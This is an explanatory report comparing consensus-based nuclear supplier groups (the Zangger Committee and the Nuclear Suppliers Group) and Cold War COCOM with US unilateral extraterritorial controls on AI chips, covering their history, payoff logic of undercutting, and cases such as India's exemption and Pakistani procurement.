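# Consensus Supplier Groups and Unilateral Extraterritorial Controls: Nuclear Exports, COCOM and AI Chips

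## Export controls and three ways of organising them

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a licence from their government before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments apply these laws to weapons and to dual-use items, which are goods and technologies that have civilian uses but can also be used by armed forces or in weapons. For example, a machine tool that shapes car parts can also shape missile parts. Few of these technologies have only one maker, so buyers tend to go elsewhere when one country applies a control alone.

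Supplier states have tried two remedies. One is to agree on shared lists of controlled goods by consensus, so that any member can block a decision. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), two overlapping groups of states that export nuclear goods, work this way. The other is for one state to claim jurisdiction over goods made abroad and press its allies to follow, as the United States does with artificial intelligence (AI) chips. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies combined the two in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which they restricted trade with communist states.

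### Licences and control lists

To get a licence, an exporter tells a national authority what the item is, who will receive it and what it will be used for. Officials then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A control list sets out which items need a licence. Its entries are technical so that they cover dangerous goods without catching harmless trade. In 2025, for instance, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) changed the temperature range in its entry for turboexpanders, which cool a gas by expanding it, to match how the machines run in practice (NSG, 2026). The NSG keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers nuclear items, such as reactors and enrichment plants, whose export requires safeguards in the receiving country. Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The second list covers dual-use items.

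Governments also care about re-export, the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A supplier state can ask the buyer's government for a promise about re-export before the sale, as members of the nuclear groups do, or it can make a law that applies directly to the foreign company that re-exports the item. Such a law is an extraterritorial control, in which one state requires its own licence for trade between other countries.

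Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in June 2026 that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve common security aims, whereas a trade sanction singles out a state or end-user to change its behaviour. COCOM never fitted this description of export controls, and US chip controls do not either.

### The undercutting problem

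Some export controls work without other countries' help. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a study for the US Congress, separates controls meant to keep an item from a foreign buyer from those meant to keep a country's own firms out of a trade or to signal disapproval. The US restriction on exporting horses for slaughter, for example, serves its moral purpose even if the foreign buyer finds horses elsewhere. But a control meant to keep bomb-making equipment from a buyer fails if another country supplies it.

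A small example with invented numbers shows why. Countries A and B can each build a plant that makes bomb fuel, and one buyer wants one plant. The contract earns the seller 10. Once the buyer has the plant, A and B both face a danger that each counts as a loss of 6. If both offer to sell, the buyer is equally likely to choose either, so each earns 5 from the contract on average. The payoffs below list A's result first.

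| | B refuses | B offers to sell |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A offers to sell** | 4, −6 | −1, −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 4 by selling and 0 by refusing. If B sells, the buyer gets the plant whatever A does, and A gets −1 by selling and −6 by refusing. Selling is therefore better for A in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both sell and each gets −1, although each would have got 0 if both had refused. Undercutting means selling a buyer an item that another supplier has refused to sell it. It is the move from the top left cell to either neighbour.

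The result depends on how the danger, *h*, compares with the value of the contract, *v*. The trap above exists when *h* lies between *v*/2 and *v*. If *h* is larger than *v*, say 12, neither country wants to be the only seller, since that would bring −2. Yet each would still sell if it expected the other to, because competing brings −7 and standing aside brings −12. Trustworthy information about the other's plans may then be enough to hold both back. If *h* is below *v*/2, say 3, a supplier comes out ahead even when both sell, so it has no reason of its own to want an agreement and will refuse to sell only under outside pressure. With the original numbers, a penalty above 4 makes B refuse if A refuses, and a penalty above 5 makes B refuse whatever A does.

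Casey's account of COCOM stresses shared information. Each government learned what the others would embargo and had less reason to fear a neighbour's secret sales. But the members faced different payoffs. The United States depended less on trade with the Soviet bloc than its European allies did, so it could more easily favour a total embargo. US chip controls rely more on penalties.

In a real market, the buyer also bargains. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argued that competing suppliers of nuclear technology cut their prices, offer more capable equipment and relax the conditions of use. A larger reactor, for example, yields more spent fuel from which the buyer can extract plutonium. A buyer with access to ten suppliers can choose from 210 different groups of four to set against each other. By Gheorghe's count, seven of the ten states that acquired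 nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2014 did so by 1974, before the NSG existed. That timing fits the argument, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970, so the count alone cannot separate the effect of the treaty from that of the suppliers' agreement.

Casey notes that a single country's refusal to export still shrinks the supply and may raise the price the buyer pays. However, that country's own exporters lose the sale to a rival.

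### Three designs compared

| | Who decides | Whom the rule binds | What happens to a violator | Named target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zangger Committee and NSG** | Members agree on lists by consensus; each government decides its own licences | Member governments, by political commitment; their exporters, through national law | No formal penalty from the group | No |
| **COCOM** | Members agreed on lists by consensus; any member could veto certain exceptions | Member governments, by political commitment; their exporters, through national law | No formal penalty from the committee | Yes: the Soviet Union, its allies, China and other communist states |
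| **US chip controls** | The US government alone | Companies anywhere that handle the covered items | The US government can restrict further exports to the company | Yes: China and other states under a US arms embargo, plus Macau |

The arrangements in the first two rows are alike in that no treaty binds their members to the lists. The Zangger Committee, which interprets the NPT's export clause, agreed at the outset that its decisions would have no legal force, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). It has 39 members. The NSG has 48, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) counted seventeen in COCOM.

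COCOM and the NSG differ in how they treat individual sales. A COCOM member that wanted to ship certain advanced goods to a proscribed country needed every other member's consent. NSG members have no such veto. They tell one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and another supplier is supposed to consult the one that refused before approving the same sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, describes this as a "no undercut" policy. In the terms of the example, the policy gives suppliers information but does not change their payoffs.

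As for targets, the nuclear groups apply general conditions, but a particular event lay behind the NSG: India's nuclear explosion of 1974.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how far the American design reaches. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company anywhere in the world needs a US licence to pass on advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The summary also mentions the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends US licensing to foreign-made items produced with specified US technology or software, or in plants that depend on them.

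Critics of the nuclear groups call them cartels. Sial (2016), in *Politics of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, recalled that the NSG was once dubbed a "denial regime" and a "cartel" that kept nuclear technology out of South Asia. *India's bid for NSG membership*, another commentary in the same Pakistani newspaper, the Daily Times, called it "a cartel of major powers". Other writers use the term neutrally or favourably. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, a *Foreign Policy* article of the 1970s, presented a supplier cartel as a way to control exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Gheorghe uses the term for any group of suppliers that follows common rules.

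A price cartel limits output so that customers pay more. The NSG's members deny doing this in their description of the group, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). They write that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licence applications. Gheorghe's model, in which one member's opposition stops a transfer, is closer to COCOM's practice. NSG members compete for the same reactor contracts but share conditions of sale, above all inspection. Critics have a stronger case when they object to who sets those conditions. The members themselves acknowledge the complaint that they impose requirements on countries that had no part in writing them.

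### Why AI chips, and who makes them

AI chips are processors that carry out many calculations at once, and developers use thousands of them to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit the supply to Chinese companies, because the same computing power can serve military and commercial ends. According to SIPRI's researchers, the United States wants to keep American technology from strengthening China's armed forces and to preserve the American lead. Chips are easier to control than software or ideas because they are physical objects, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the most advanced ones are hard to stockpile.

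The same paper places the key companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. American firms such as Nvidia lead in design. Taiwan's TSMC does most of the advanced fabrication, the making of chips from silicon wafers, while South Korean firms make chips and much of the memory used alongside the processors. The machinery comes mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The Dutch company ASML dominates advanced lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). ASML depends on the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf. No country on this list can make a leading AI chip by itself, so the United States needs the others to refuse exports as well. It can press them to do so because they depend on American designs, tools and software.

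### Compliance, durability and resentment

The designs can be compared on three outcomes. The first is compliance, meaning whether governments refuse the sales they have agreed to refuse and whether companies obey the rules. Compliance is hard to observe. COCOM never published its lists, and Zangger Committee members circulate their annual export returns in confidence, so outsiders learn of many breaches only through a scandal or a prosecution. Compliance is also different from success, because a supplier could obey every guideline and still help a country build controlled items. In the early 1990s evidence emerged that a party to the NPT had bought dual-use items that the NSG's guidelines did not yet cover and had used them to build items on the trigger list. The group's paper does not name the country, which was Iraq.

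Durability is whether the rules last and keep working as technology and politics change. COCOM operated for 44 years. The NSG's guidelines have stood since 1978, although the group was inactive until 1991. The US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025, but after protests from industry and allies it announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Age alone can be a misleading measure of durability. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) concludes from COCOM that control regimes grow over time, and that growth weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Customers also adapt. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that denying chips to China strengthens the incentive to build a supply chain free of US involvement.

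Resentment here means the damage that controls do to relations with allies and customers. It comes mostly from customers and would-be members in the case of the nuclear groups, and from allies as well as China in the case of US chip controls. The current dispute concerns the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend American controls to allies' chipmaking equipment if those allies did not adopt comparable restrictions within 150 days. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026. The European Union's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, made a more general objection in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026): "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, since governments often protest and then comply. Resentment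 matters more when it leads a state to block a rule, retaliate or buy elsewhere.

### Timeline, 1949 to December 2026

- **1949–1950:** Western governments negotiate an embargo list for the Soviet bloc; COCOM begins work in January 1950.
- **1971–1974:** Fifteen states meet in Vienna as the Zangger Committee and agree on a trigger list.
- **1975–1978:** Supplier states meet in London, form the NSG and publish its guidelines.
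- **1982:** The United States extends its controls on Soviet pipeline equipment to firms in Europe.
- **1992:** The NSG adds dual-use controls and requires full-scope safeguards, the inspection of all a customer's nuclear activities.
- **1994:** COCOM closes; the broader Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods follows in 1996.
- **2008:** The NSG permits civil nuclear trade with India, which is outside the NPT.
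- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **2023:** Japan and the Netherlands move towards similar limits; China begins widening its controls on critical materials.
- **January–May 2025:** The United States issues the AI Diffusion Rule, then declines to enforce it.
- **November 2026:** A US rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.
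- **December 2026:** The MATCH Act is still before Congress, and European governments oppose it.

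## How the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on shared lists

The shared nuclear lists grew out of a phrase that the NPT does not define, "especially designed or prepared". Under Article III.2, each party undertakes not to supply certain goods to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the nuclear material involved. The goods include uranium, thorium and plutonium, as well as equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium). A reactor vessel plainly qualifies, but a pump may or may not. A government that read the phrase narrowly could let its companies sell an item without safeguards when a stricter government would require them.

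### The Zangger Committee's trigger list

Fifteen supplier states tried to settle the meaning at informal meetings in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. According to the committee's own history in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they also wanted to meet their treaty duty "on a basis of fair commercial competition", meaning that no supplier should win contracts by asking for less inspection.

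The Zangger Committee's members reached consensus in 1972 on two memoranda, which are dated 14 August 1974. Memorandum A defines the nuclear material covered. Memorandum B lists equipment and other materials, and now includes reactors, heavy water, and enrichment and reprocessing plants. Together they are called the trigger list because exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards. A customer outside the NPT must promise not to divert the material to nuclear explosives and accept IAEA safeguards on it. It may re-export listed items to another state outside the treaty only if that state also accepts safeguards.

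Under safeguards of this kind, if a supplier sells such a customer a reactor, inspectors check the fuel in it and the plutonium it produces, but not a second reactor that the customer builds without foreign help.

Each member sent the others a note declaring that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law, rather than signing a joint agreement. All but three also wrote identical letters to the head of the IAEA, which published them in September 1974. The members also agreed to exchange confidential returns every April, listing the exports each has made or licensed to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. The returns let members check on one another, but only after a government has approved a sale.

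Members revise the list by consensus as technology changes. They added detail on centrifuge enrichment in 1984, made their largest expansion of the enrichment section in 1994 and added uranium conversion plants in 2000. In the latest revision, in November 2025, they clarified that deuterium and heavy water need a licence under the list only if they are for use in a nuclear reactor.

The treaty's wording also limits what the committee can cover. Dual-use items fall outside its mandate because, like a machine tool that can shape centrifuge parts, they are not "especially designed" for that purpose. The mandate also excludes technology, such as the design information for a reactor. Another weakness in 1974 was that France, a major nuclear exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and did not belong to the committee.

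### India's test and Kissinger's small meeting

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a study of British government archives, notes that the reactor came without safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed.

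US officials had seen the need for a wider group even before the test. A US government report from March 1974, included in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), warned that suppliers might ignore the Zangger Committee if they feared that France would undercut them. France was outside the committee and seemed unlikely to join. Charles Van Doren, a US official, told the British that the committee's link to the NPT made its approach unacceptable to exporters such as France.

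Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, decided in August 1974 to bring the suppliers together. His advisers proposed either a large, well-publicised conference or a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the small meeting, probably because a few major suppliers were more likely to agree. He also wanted other countries to share the work. He told his staff that he did not want his country "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States.

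The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union, making seven founders in all. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it could become one, and it had co-sponsored the NPT. US officials wondered how it would react to being the only communist state in the group, and they planned to assure it that its allies could join later. The United States was seeking Soviet help in controlling nuclear exports while running an embargo against the Soviet Union through COCOM.

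By December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had accepted the invitation. West Germany said it would come if all the key suppliers did, which meant France. Japan had not replied, and US officials doubted that it would join without France either. A French refusal could therefore have kept three of the seven suppliers out of the group. West Germany's answer resembles the earlier numerical case in which a supplier will hold back if it trusts its rivals to do the same. It may also have been a convenient way to delay, since West Germany was negotiating a large nuclear deal with Brazil.

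### The bargain with France

French officials feared joining what poorer countries would see as a "cartel" of nuclear "haves". They also feared that the other suppliers would isolate them at the meeting and press them to change their policies. When the French predicted that the talks would produce only the least common denominator, George Vest, a senior State Department official, conceded that this was "the nature of such activities".

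The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for agreement by consensus, confidential meetings and no effect on contracts France had already signed. Kissinger gave these assurances to the French ambassador on 18 April 1975 and confirmed them in a letter. The suppliers met in London a week later.

The protection for existing contracts left one of the most worrying sales of the period, a French reprocessing plant for Pakistan, outside the group's decisions. The United States pursued the matter with France directly, and in 1977 France told Pakistan that it would cancel the transfer.

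French officials said in 1975, according to Stewart, that they did not want a COCOM-like regime for nuclear technology, and they refused to create any formal institution. France accepted a veto over the rules but not a COCOM-style veto over individual exports, and the NSG still works this way. It has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the documents, the United States runs the information system and Germany hosts the public website.

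The need for French consent weakened the first guidelines, and some of the weaker wording remains. The table compares three American proposals from the National Security Archive's papers with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023).

| What the United States proposed | What the suppliers agreed in 1975 | What the 2023 text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities | Safeguards on supplied items and on what the customer derives from them | Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities, a condition since 1992 |
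| Stringent conditions on sales to unstable regions | Regular consultation on "sensitive cases" | Consultation on such cases, as each supplier "deems appropriate" |
| Compulsory supplier involvement in enrichment and reprocessing plants | Encouragement of such involvement | Encouragement of such involvement |

Full-scope safeguards, the proposal in the first row, caused the most serious dispute. Before a meeting in September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and thought two more would follow if France did. France objected that the condition was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", which it had refused to accept. The suppliers completed their guidelines that November without the condition. The United States required full-scope safeguards for its own exports by law in 1978, but the NSG did so only in 1992, after a gap of more than a decade in its meetings.

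The suppliers kept the guidelines secret to spare France embarrassment, but the secrecy fed the suspicion France had feared. Details leaked to the press, and developing countries complained about a secret cartel. Exporters also needed to know the rules. In September 1977 the suppliers agreed to publish the guidelines, although the US State Department had been reluctant to release a text that did not require full-scope safeguards. Eight more governments had joined by then or were about to: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The IAEA published the text in February 1978 on behalf of all fifteen governments.

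### Nuclear items: the Part 1 guidelines

Part 1 of the NSG's guidelines covers its trigger list, which resembles the Zangger Committee's but extends to technology. Before a member government lets a company sell a reactor, for example, to a country without nuclear weapons, it should check that the country has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force. The guidelines make exceptions for exports essential to the safety of an existing plant and for older contracts, generally those from before April 1992.

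The supplier's government should also obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government that it will not use the reactor for any nuclear explosive, will protect the reactor against theft and sabotage, and will accept replacement safeguards if its agreement with the IAEA ends. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the buyer rejects other checks, the buyer should return the goods at the supplier's request. Even with all these assurances, the supplier should refuse the sale unless it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The members added this "non-proliferation principle" in 1994 to deal with countries that have joined the NPT but may not keep to it.

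The controls all rest on promises between governments, and retransfer assurances extend the conditions to later sales. If the buyer passes the reactor to a third country, or exports a reactor it built with the supplier's technology, the receiving country must give the same assurances as the original buyer. The buyer also needs the original supplier's consent to retransfer enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plants, or material usable in weapons.

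Exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants face stricter conditions because these plants can produce bomb material directly. The buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, follow the NSG's guidelines and accept wider IAEA inspections or, for the time being, an approved regional arrangement. For an enrichment plant, the supplier should seek a binding promise that the buyer will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent. If the plant uses established enrichment technology, the supplier should also deliver the equipment in a form the buyer cannot copy.

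If the IAEA's board finds that a customer has broken its safeguards agreement, the members meet within a month to compare their policies and decide on a response. Each government, or the UN Security Council, still decides whether to stop exports.

### Dual-use items: the Part 2 guidelines

A safeguards agreement helps less with dual-use items, because a machine tool may go to a factory that holds no nuclear material. Part 2, which the members adopted in 1992, therefore relies on licensing officials to judge risk. According to the version in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), suppliers should refuse an export if it is for use in a nuclear explosive or in unsafeguarded nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons, or if it carries an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to such uses.

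Officials consider whether the item suits its stated use, whether that use makes sense for the buyer and whether the buyer has a record of secret procurement. They should get a statement of where and how the buyer will use the item, and a promise that the buyer will not use the item or any copy of it for a forbidden purpose. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, they should also get a promise that the buyer will seek the supplier's consent before any retransfer.

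The no-undercut policy addresses cases where two governments reach different conclusions about the same buyer. Members send one another denial notices when they refuse a licence. A government that receives a notice and consults the sender may learn something about the buyer that its own officials had missed, but it can still grant the licence.

The second supplier needs the notice before it decides. Stewart writes that in the early 1990s members worried about delays in circulating notices and moved to a computerised system. The notices also affect nuclear sales, because under Part 1 suppliers should be especially cautious with sensitive exports to a country that is home to organisations on active denial notices from more than one member.

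The dual-use list sets exact technical limits, so a buyer can order a machine that falls just outside them. Under the catch-all clause, which the NSG adopted in 2004, governments should require a licence for any unlisted item that is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity. This closes the loophole only if officials or the exporter have some idea of what the buyer intends. The guidelines merely encourage members to share refusals under the clause.

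### National licensing without a penalty for governments

Members decide every licence application themselves. In the United States, three agencies share this work, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC licenses nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy regulates nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items.

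Both sets of guidelines call for national laws with enforcement measures and penalties for exporters who violate them. Neither set provides for a fine, suspension or expulsion if a government itself approves a sale that breaks the guidelines. Other members can object, but compliance then depends on the government's own willingness and its concern for relations with them. This problem arose as early as 1994, when, according to Stewart, Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant to India raised concern that members were not keeping their new commitment on full-scope safeguards.

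The group's members write, in a description that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, that almost all their refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. That would suggest that they rarely refuse ordinary customers, but it is the suppliers' own account and leaves out the sales that they should have refused and did not.

### From a proposal to national law: the turboexpander

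Members keep the lists up to date, as they did in 2025 when they changed the turboexpander entry. A turboexpander can cool hydrogen until it liquefies, and a plant can then distil out deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, as India's Canadian reactor did. Turboexpanders belong on the dual-use list because ordinary industry uses them too.

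Technical proposals can go to the Technical Experts Group, which considers questions such as whether a limit has become outdated. It makes recommendations to the Consultative Group, where members discuss the guidelines and lists during the year. The Consultative Group reports to the plenary, the annual meeting of all 48 members, and any member can block a change. Members still agreed on 54 amendments in a technical review of both lists between 2010 and 2013.

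The turboexpander change came out of the 2025 plenary in Cape Town. According to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group presented in May 2026, members lowered the outlet temperature range in the entry and added helium to the gases it covers. The group's website dates the updated dual-use list to July 2025. These annual updates are preliminary. Every three years the group sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA, which published the latest set on 21 April 2026.

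Neither step changes what a company may export. Each government has to amend its own rules, and decides whether to act on the annual update or wait for the IAEA's publication. In the European Union, the regulation containing the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) is binding and applies directly in every member state. The Commission adopted it in September 2025, after the NSG's July update. But according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the new list drew on the NSG's text of July 2024, so it left the turboexpander change to a later revision.

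Delays can be much longer. The United States took four years to adopt some changes that it had itself approved in the NSG. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2023), a rule that took effect in August 2023, adopted changes that the NSG had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022, according to *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*.

In the meantime, members apply different versions of a list they all accept. Until a government adopts the new wording on helium, for example, its companies do not need a licence under that entry for a turboexpander built only for helium. The catch-all clause may still apply if there are signs of a weapons purpose. The difference probably matters little for a small technical correction, but it would matter more for a new entry covering an item that a weapons programme was already trying to buy.

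### Membership

All 39 members of the Zangger Committee are parties to the NPT and can supply items on the Committee's list. They also belong to the NSG, which has 48 members. The other nine are Brazil, Cyprus, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico and Serbia. Both groups admit new members by consensus. The NSG weighs whether an applicant can supply listed items, has working export controls and belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, but it doesn't strictly require any of these. Members can therefore argue over whether to admit India, which is not a party to the NPT but has had an exemption for civil nuclear trade since 2008.

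Most NSG members lack a self-sufficient nuclear fuel industry and import much of what they need. When they buy, they give the same assurances as customers outside the group. This makes the NSG look less like a sellers' cartel than its critics suggest, but only importers inside the group can veto a rule change. A non-member may declare that it will follow the guidelines, and the NSG counts this in its favour if it later applies to join, but the declaration gives it no vote.

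## What the consensus rule delayed, blocked and preserved in nuclear supply

The need for unanimity can stop a group from meeting as well as from changing its rules. The NSG's members held a full meeting in September 1977 and did not hold another until March 1991. In between, they had a trigger list and public conditions of sale, but no common requirement for full-scope safeguards and no list of dual-use items. Stewart concludes from the British archives that the NSG of the 1970s was incomplete and began to work properly only with the 1992 reforms.

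### The gap from 1977 to 1991

The main obstacle was France's refusal to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all of a customer's nuclear plants. In August 1975 British officials suggested a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would also come under safeguards. This would have spread inspection through a customer's nuclear industry without France having to accept full-scope safeguards in principle. The Americans doubted that France would agree, but hoped the French would dislike the idea enough to settle for a compromise in which only sales of sensitive equipment and technology would require full-scope safeguards. France accepted neither the contamination rule nor the compromise.

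The French veto only partly explains why the meetings stopped. France told its partners that it opposed further meetings because developing countries would suspect the suppliers of tightening the rules. But it told Britain that it would not block another meeting if the others generally wanted one. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue, but the United States had other priorities. President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, was most concerned about reprocessing. He had proposed an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, partly to build a case against reprocessing. Joseph Nye, Carter's senior official for non-proliferation, later told Stewart that the study had kicked full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". The study ended in the early 1980s and did not show that countries could do without reprocessing.

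The National Security Archive says the meetings ended in 1978. The difference probably depends on what counts as a meeting, since a working group on overlapping supplier obligations met in May and June of that year.

### Inverters for Pakistan

An inverter changes the frequency of an electric current. Lifts and factory machines use ordinary inverters, but a gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it very fast, needs one with an unusually high frequency. In 1974 the engineer A. Q. Khan passed Pakistan centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO, and from 1977 he was buying parts across Europe. Most of these parts also had civilian uses, so the trigger list did not cover them.

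According to Stewart, Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, and inferred that Pakistan was building centrifuges. Britain could control its own sales, ask other governments to do the same, or seek a general rule through the NSG. One official said that treating every sale of such "grey area" goods as suspect would "seriously penalize British exports", but that accepting any reasonable explanation from the buyer risked diversion to a weapons programme.

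Britain decided to put inverters under export control in October 1978, after officials met the manufacturer Emerson. A Department of Trade official doubted the control would work and worried about its effect on other trade, but accepted that there was no other practical way to stop the sale. He assumed that Britain would refuse a licence only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be.

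If Britain alone had controlled inverter exports, Pakistan would have bought from another seller, so Britain approached other governments one at a time. It began with five countries that it believed made suitable inverters: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy might also have made them. Britain did not approach the Soviet Union, China, India, Brazil or several others that it thought could start production if they wished.

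Officials avoided the NSG because they feared that the Soviet Union would exploit the matter politically while Britain was trying to keep Pakistan from moving closer to Moscow, and because France preferred informal contacts. The United States was running its own diplomatic campaign against Pakistan's programme, but concentrated on reprocessing.

By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges. Histories of Khan's purchasing report that Emerson's British factory shipped a first batch of inverters before the new control stopped a larger order.

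Stewart thinks that if the NSG had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main place to coordinate controls on dual-use goods. That is plausible for the 1980s, when governments adopted these controls slowly and unevenly, but less convincing for the inverters. The NSG was still meeting when Britain first learned of Pakistan's interest, and its members discussed dual-use goods without negotiating seriously about them. Britain's worry about the Soviet Union would also have applied had the group been meeting in 1978, since a government with intelligence about a buyer may not want to share it with every member of a group that includes its rivals.

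In 1981 Britain proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee. It argued that the committee had more members than the NSG and was less open to charges of discrimination because its authority came from the NPT. The resulting controls were narrow because the committee's mandate did not cover dual-use goods.

### How the deadlock ended in 1991 and 1992

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War gave the suppliers a reason to meet again. They already knew about the dual-use problem. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that wrote the new dual-use rules, rejected the claim that Iraq's purchases had suddenly revealed the problem. He said the war led to the support needed for an early agreement.

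The French position changed at about the same time. By March 1991 France had signalled that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and in June it announced that it would join the NPT. The NSG adopted the requirement in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, four months before France formally acceded to the treaty. France's decision to join mattered more than its accession, because once it had decided, it could no longer object that the requirement would impose the NPT's obligations indirectly.

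Other changes also made agreement easier. Every member now belonged to the NPT or was about to join, so the rule would not disrupt trade within the group. The United States, Germany and most other members had already announced some form of full-scope requirement, although British officials described its implementation as "patchy". The 1992 agreement mainly made this requirement a common standard.

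Members agreed on the dual-use list in less than a year, reaching consensus in February 1992 after a working group had met four times in the nine months to January. COCOM was removing some nuclear-related items from its own list in this period, which made a replacement more urgent. Britain's Ministry of Defence worried that other members might apply the new rules to states with nuclear weapons and make it harder to buy items for Britain's programme.

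The members could agree only to keep "exercising restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing plants. The stricter conditions now in the guidelines date from 2011, according to Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*.

### The exemption for India

India could not meet the 1992 requirement, because it had nuclear weapons and kept part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors. In 2005 the United States nevertheless agreed to open civil nuclear trade with India. India would separate its civilian and military plants and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. The US Congress made the deal conditional on an NSG decision by consensus.

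The NSG met in Vienna in August 2008 and failed to agree on an exemption for India. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland wanted conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another weapon and a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States revised its draft, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, telephoned foreign ministers to win their support. On 5 September, during a second meeting, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated India's commitment to a voluntary moratorium on testing, which gave the holdouts something they could cite at home. The members approved the exemption the next day.

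The final text referred to India's commitments and provided for consultations if circumstances changed. It did not state that trade would end automatically after a test, and it did not ban enrichment and reprocessing sales outright.

A comparison with France in 1975 shows that equal vetoes do not give members equal power. France was a major supplier, and its refusal to join could have kept others out of the group. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had no reactor exports to withhold. They could only block a deal that the United States, France and Russia all wanted, and each risked being the last government holding out.

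Supporters of the exemption pointed out that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. Opponents argued that it rewarded India, which had stayed outside the NPT, with trade that other states had joined the treaty to get. The National Security Archive describes it as an exception that "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to supply a second. Pakistan, like India, is outside the NPT and does not accept full-scope safeguards. But the NSG's requirement for such safeguards applies to governments that joined after April 1992 only for agreements they made after joining. China later cited this provision to defend the sale of a third and fourth reactor at Chashma, saying the sale came under a 2003 agreement with Pakistan.

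The United States objected that China had not mentioned these reactors when it joined and would need an exemption like India's. China did not ask for one, and the two reactors began operating in 2016 and 2017. Two larger Chinese reactors near Karachi followed in 2021 and 2022, and work on a fifth Chashma reactor began in December 2024.

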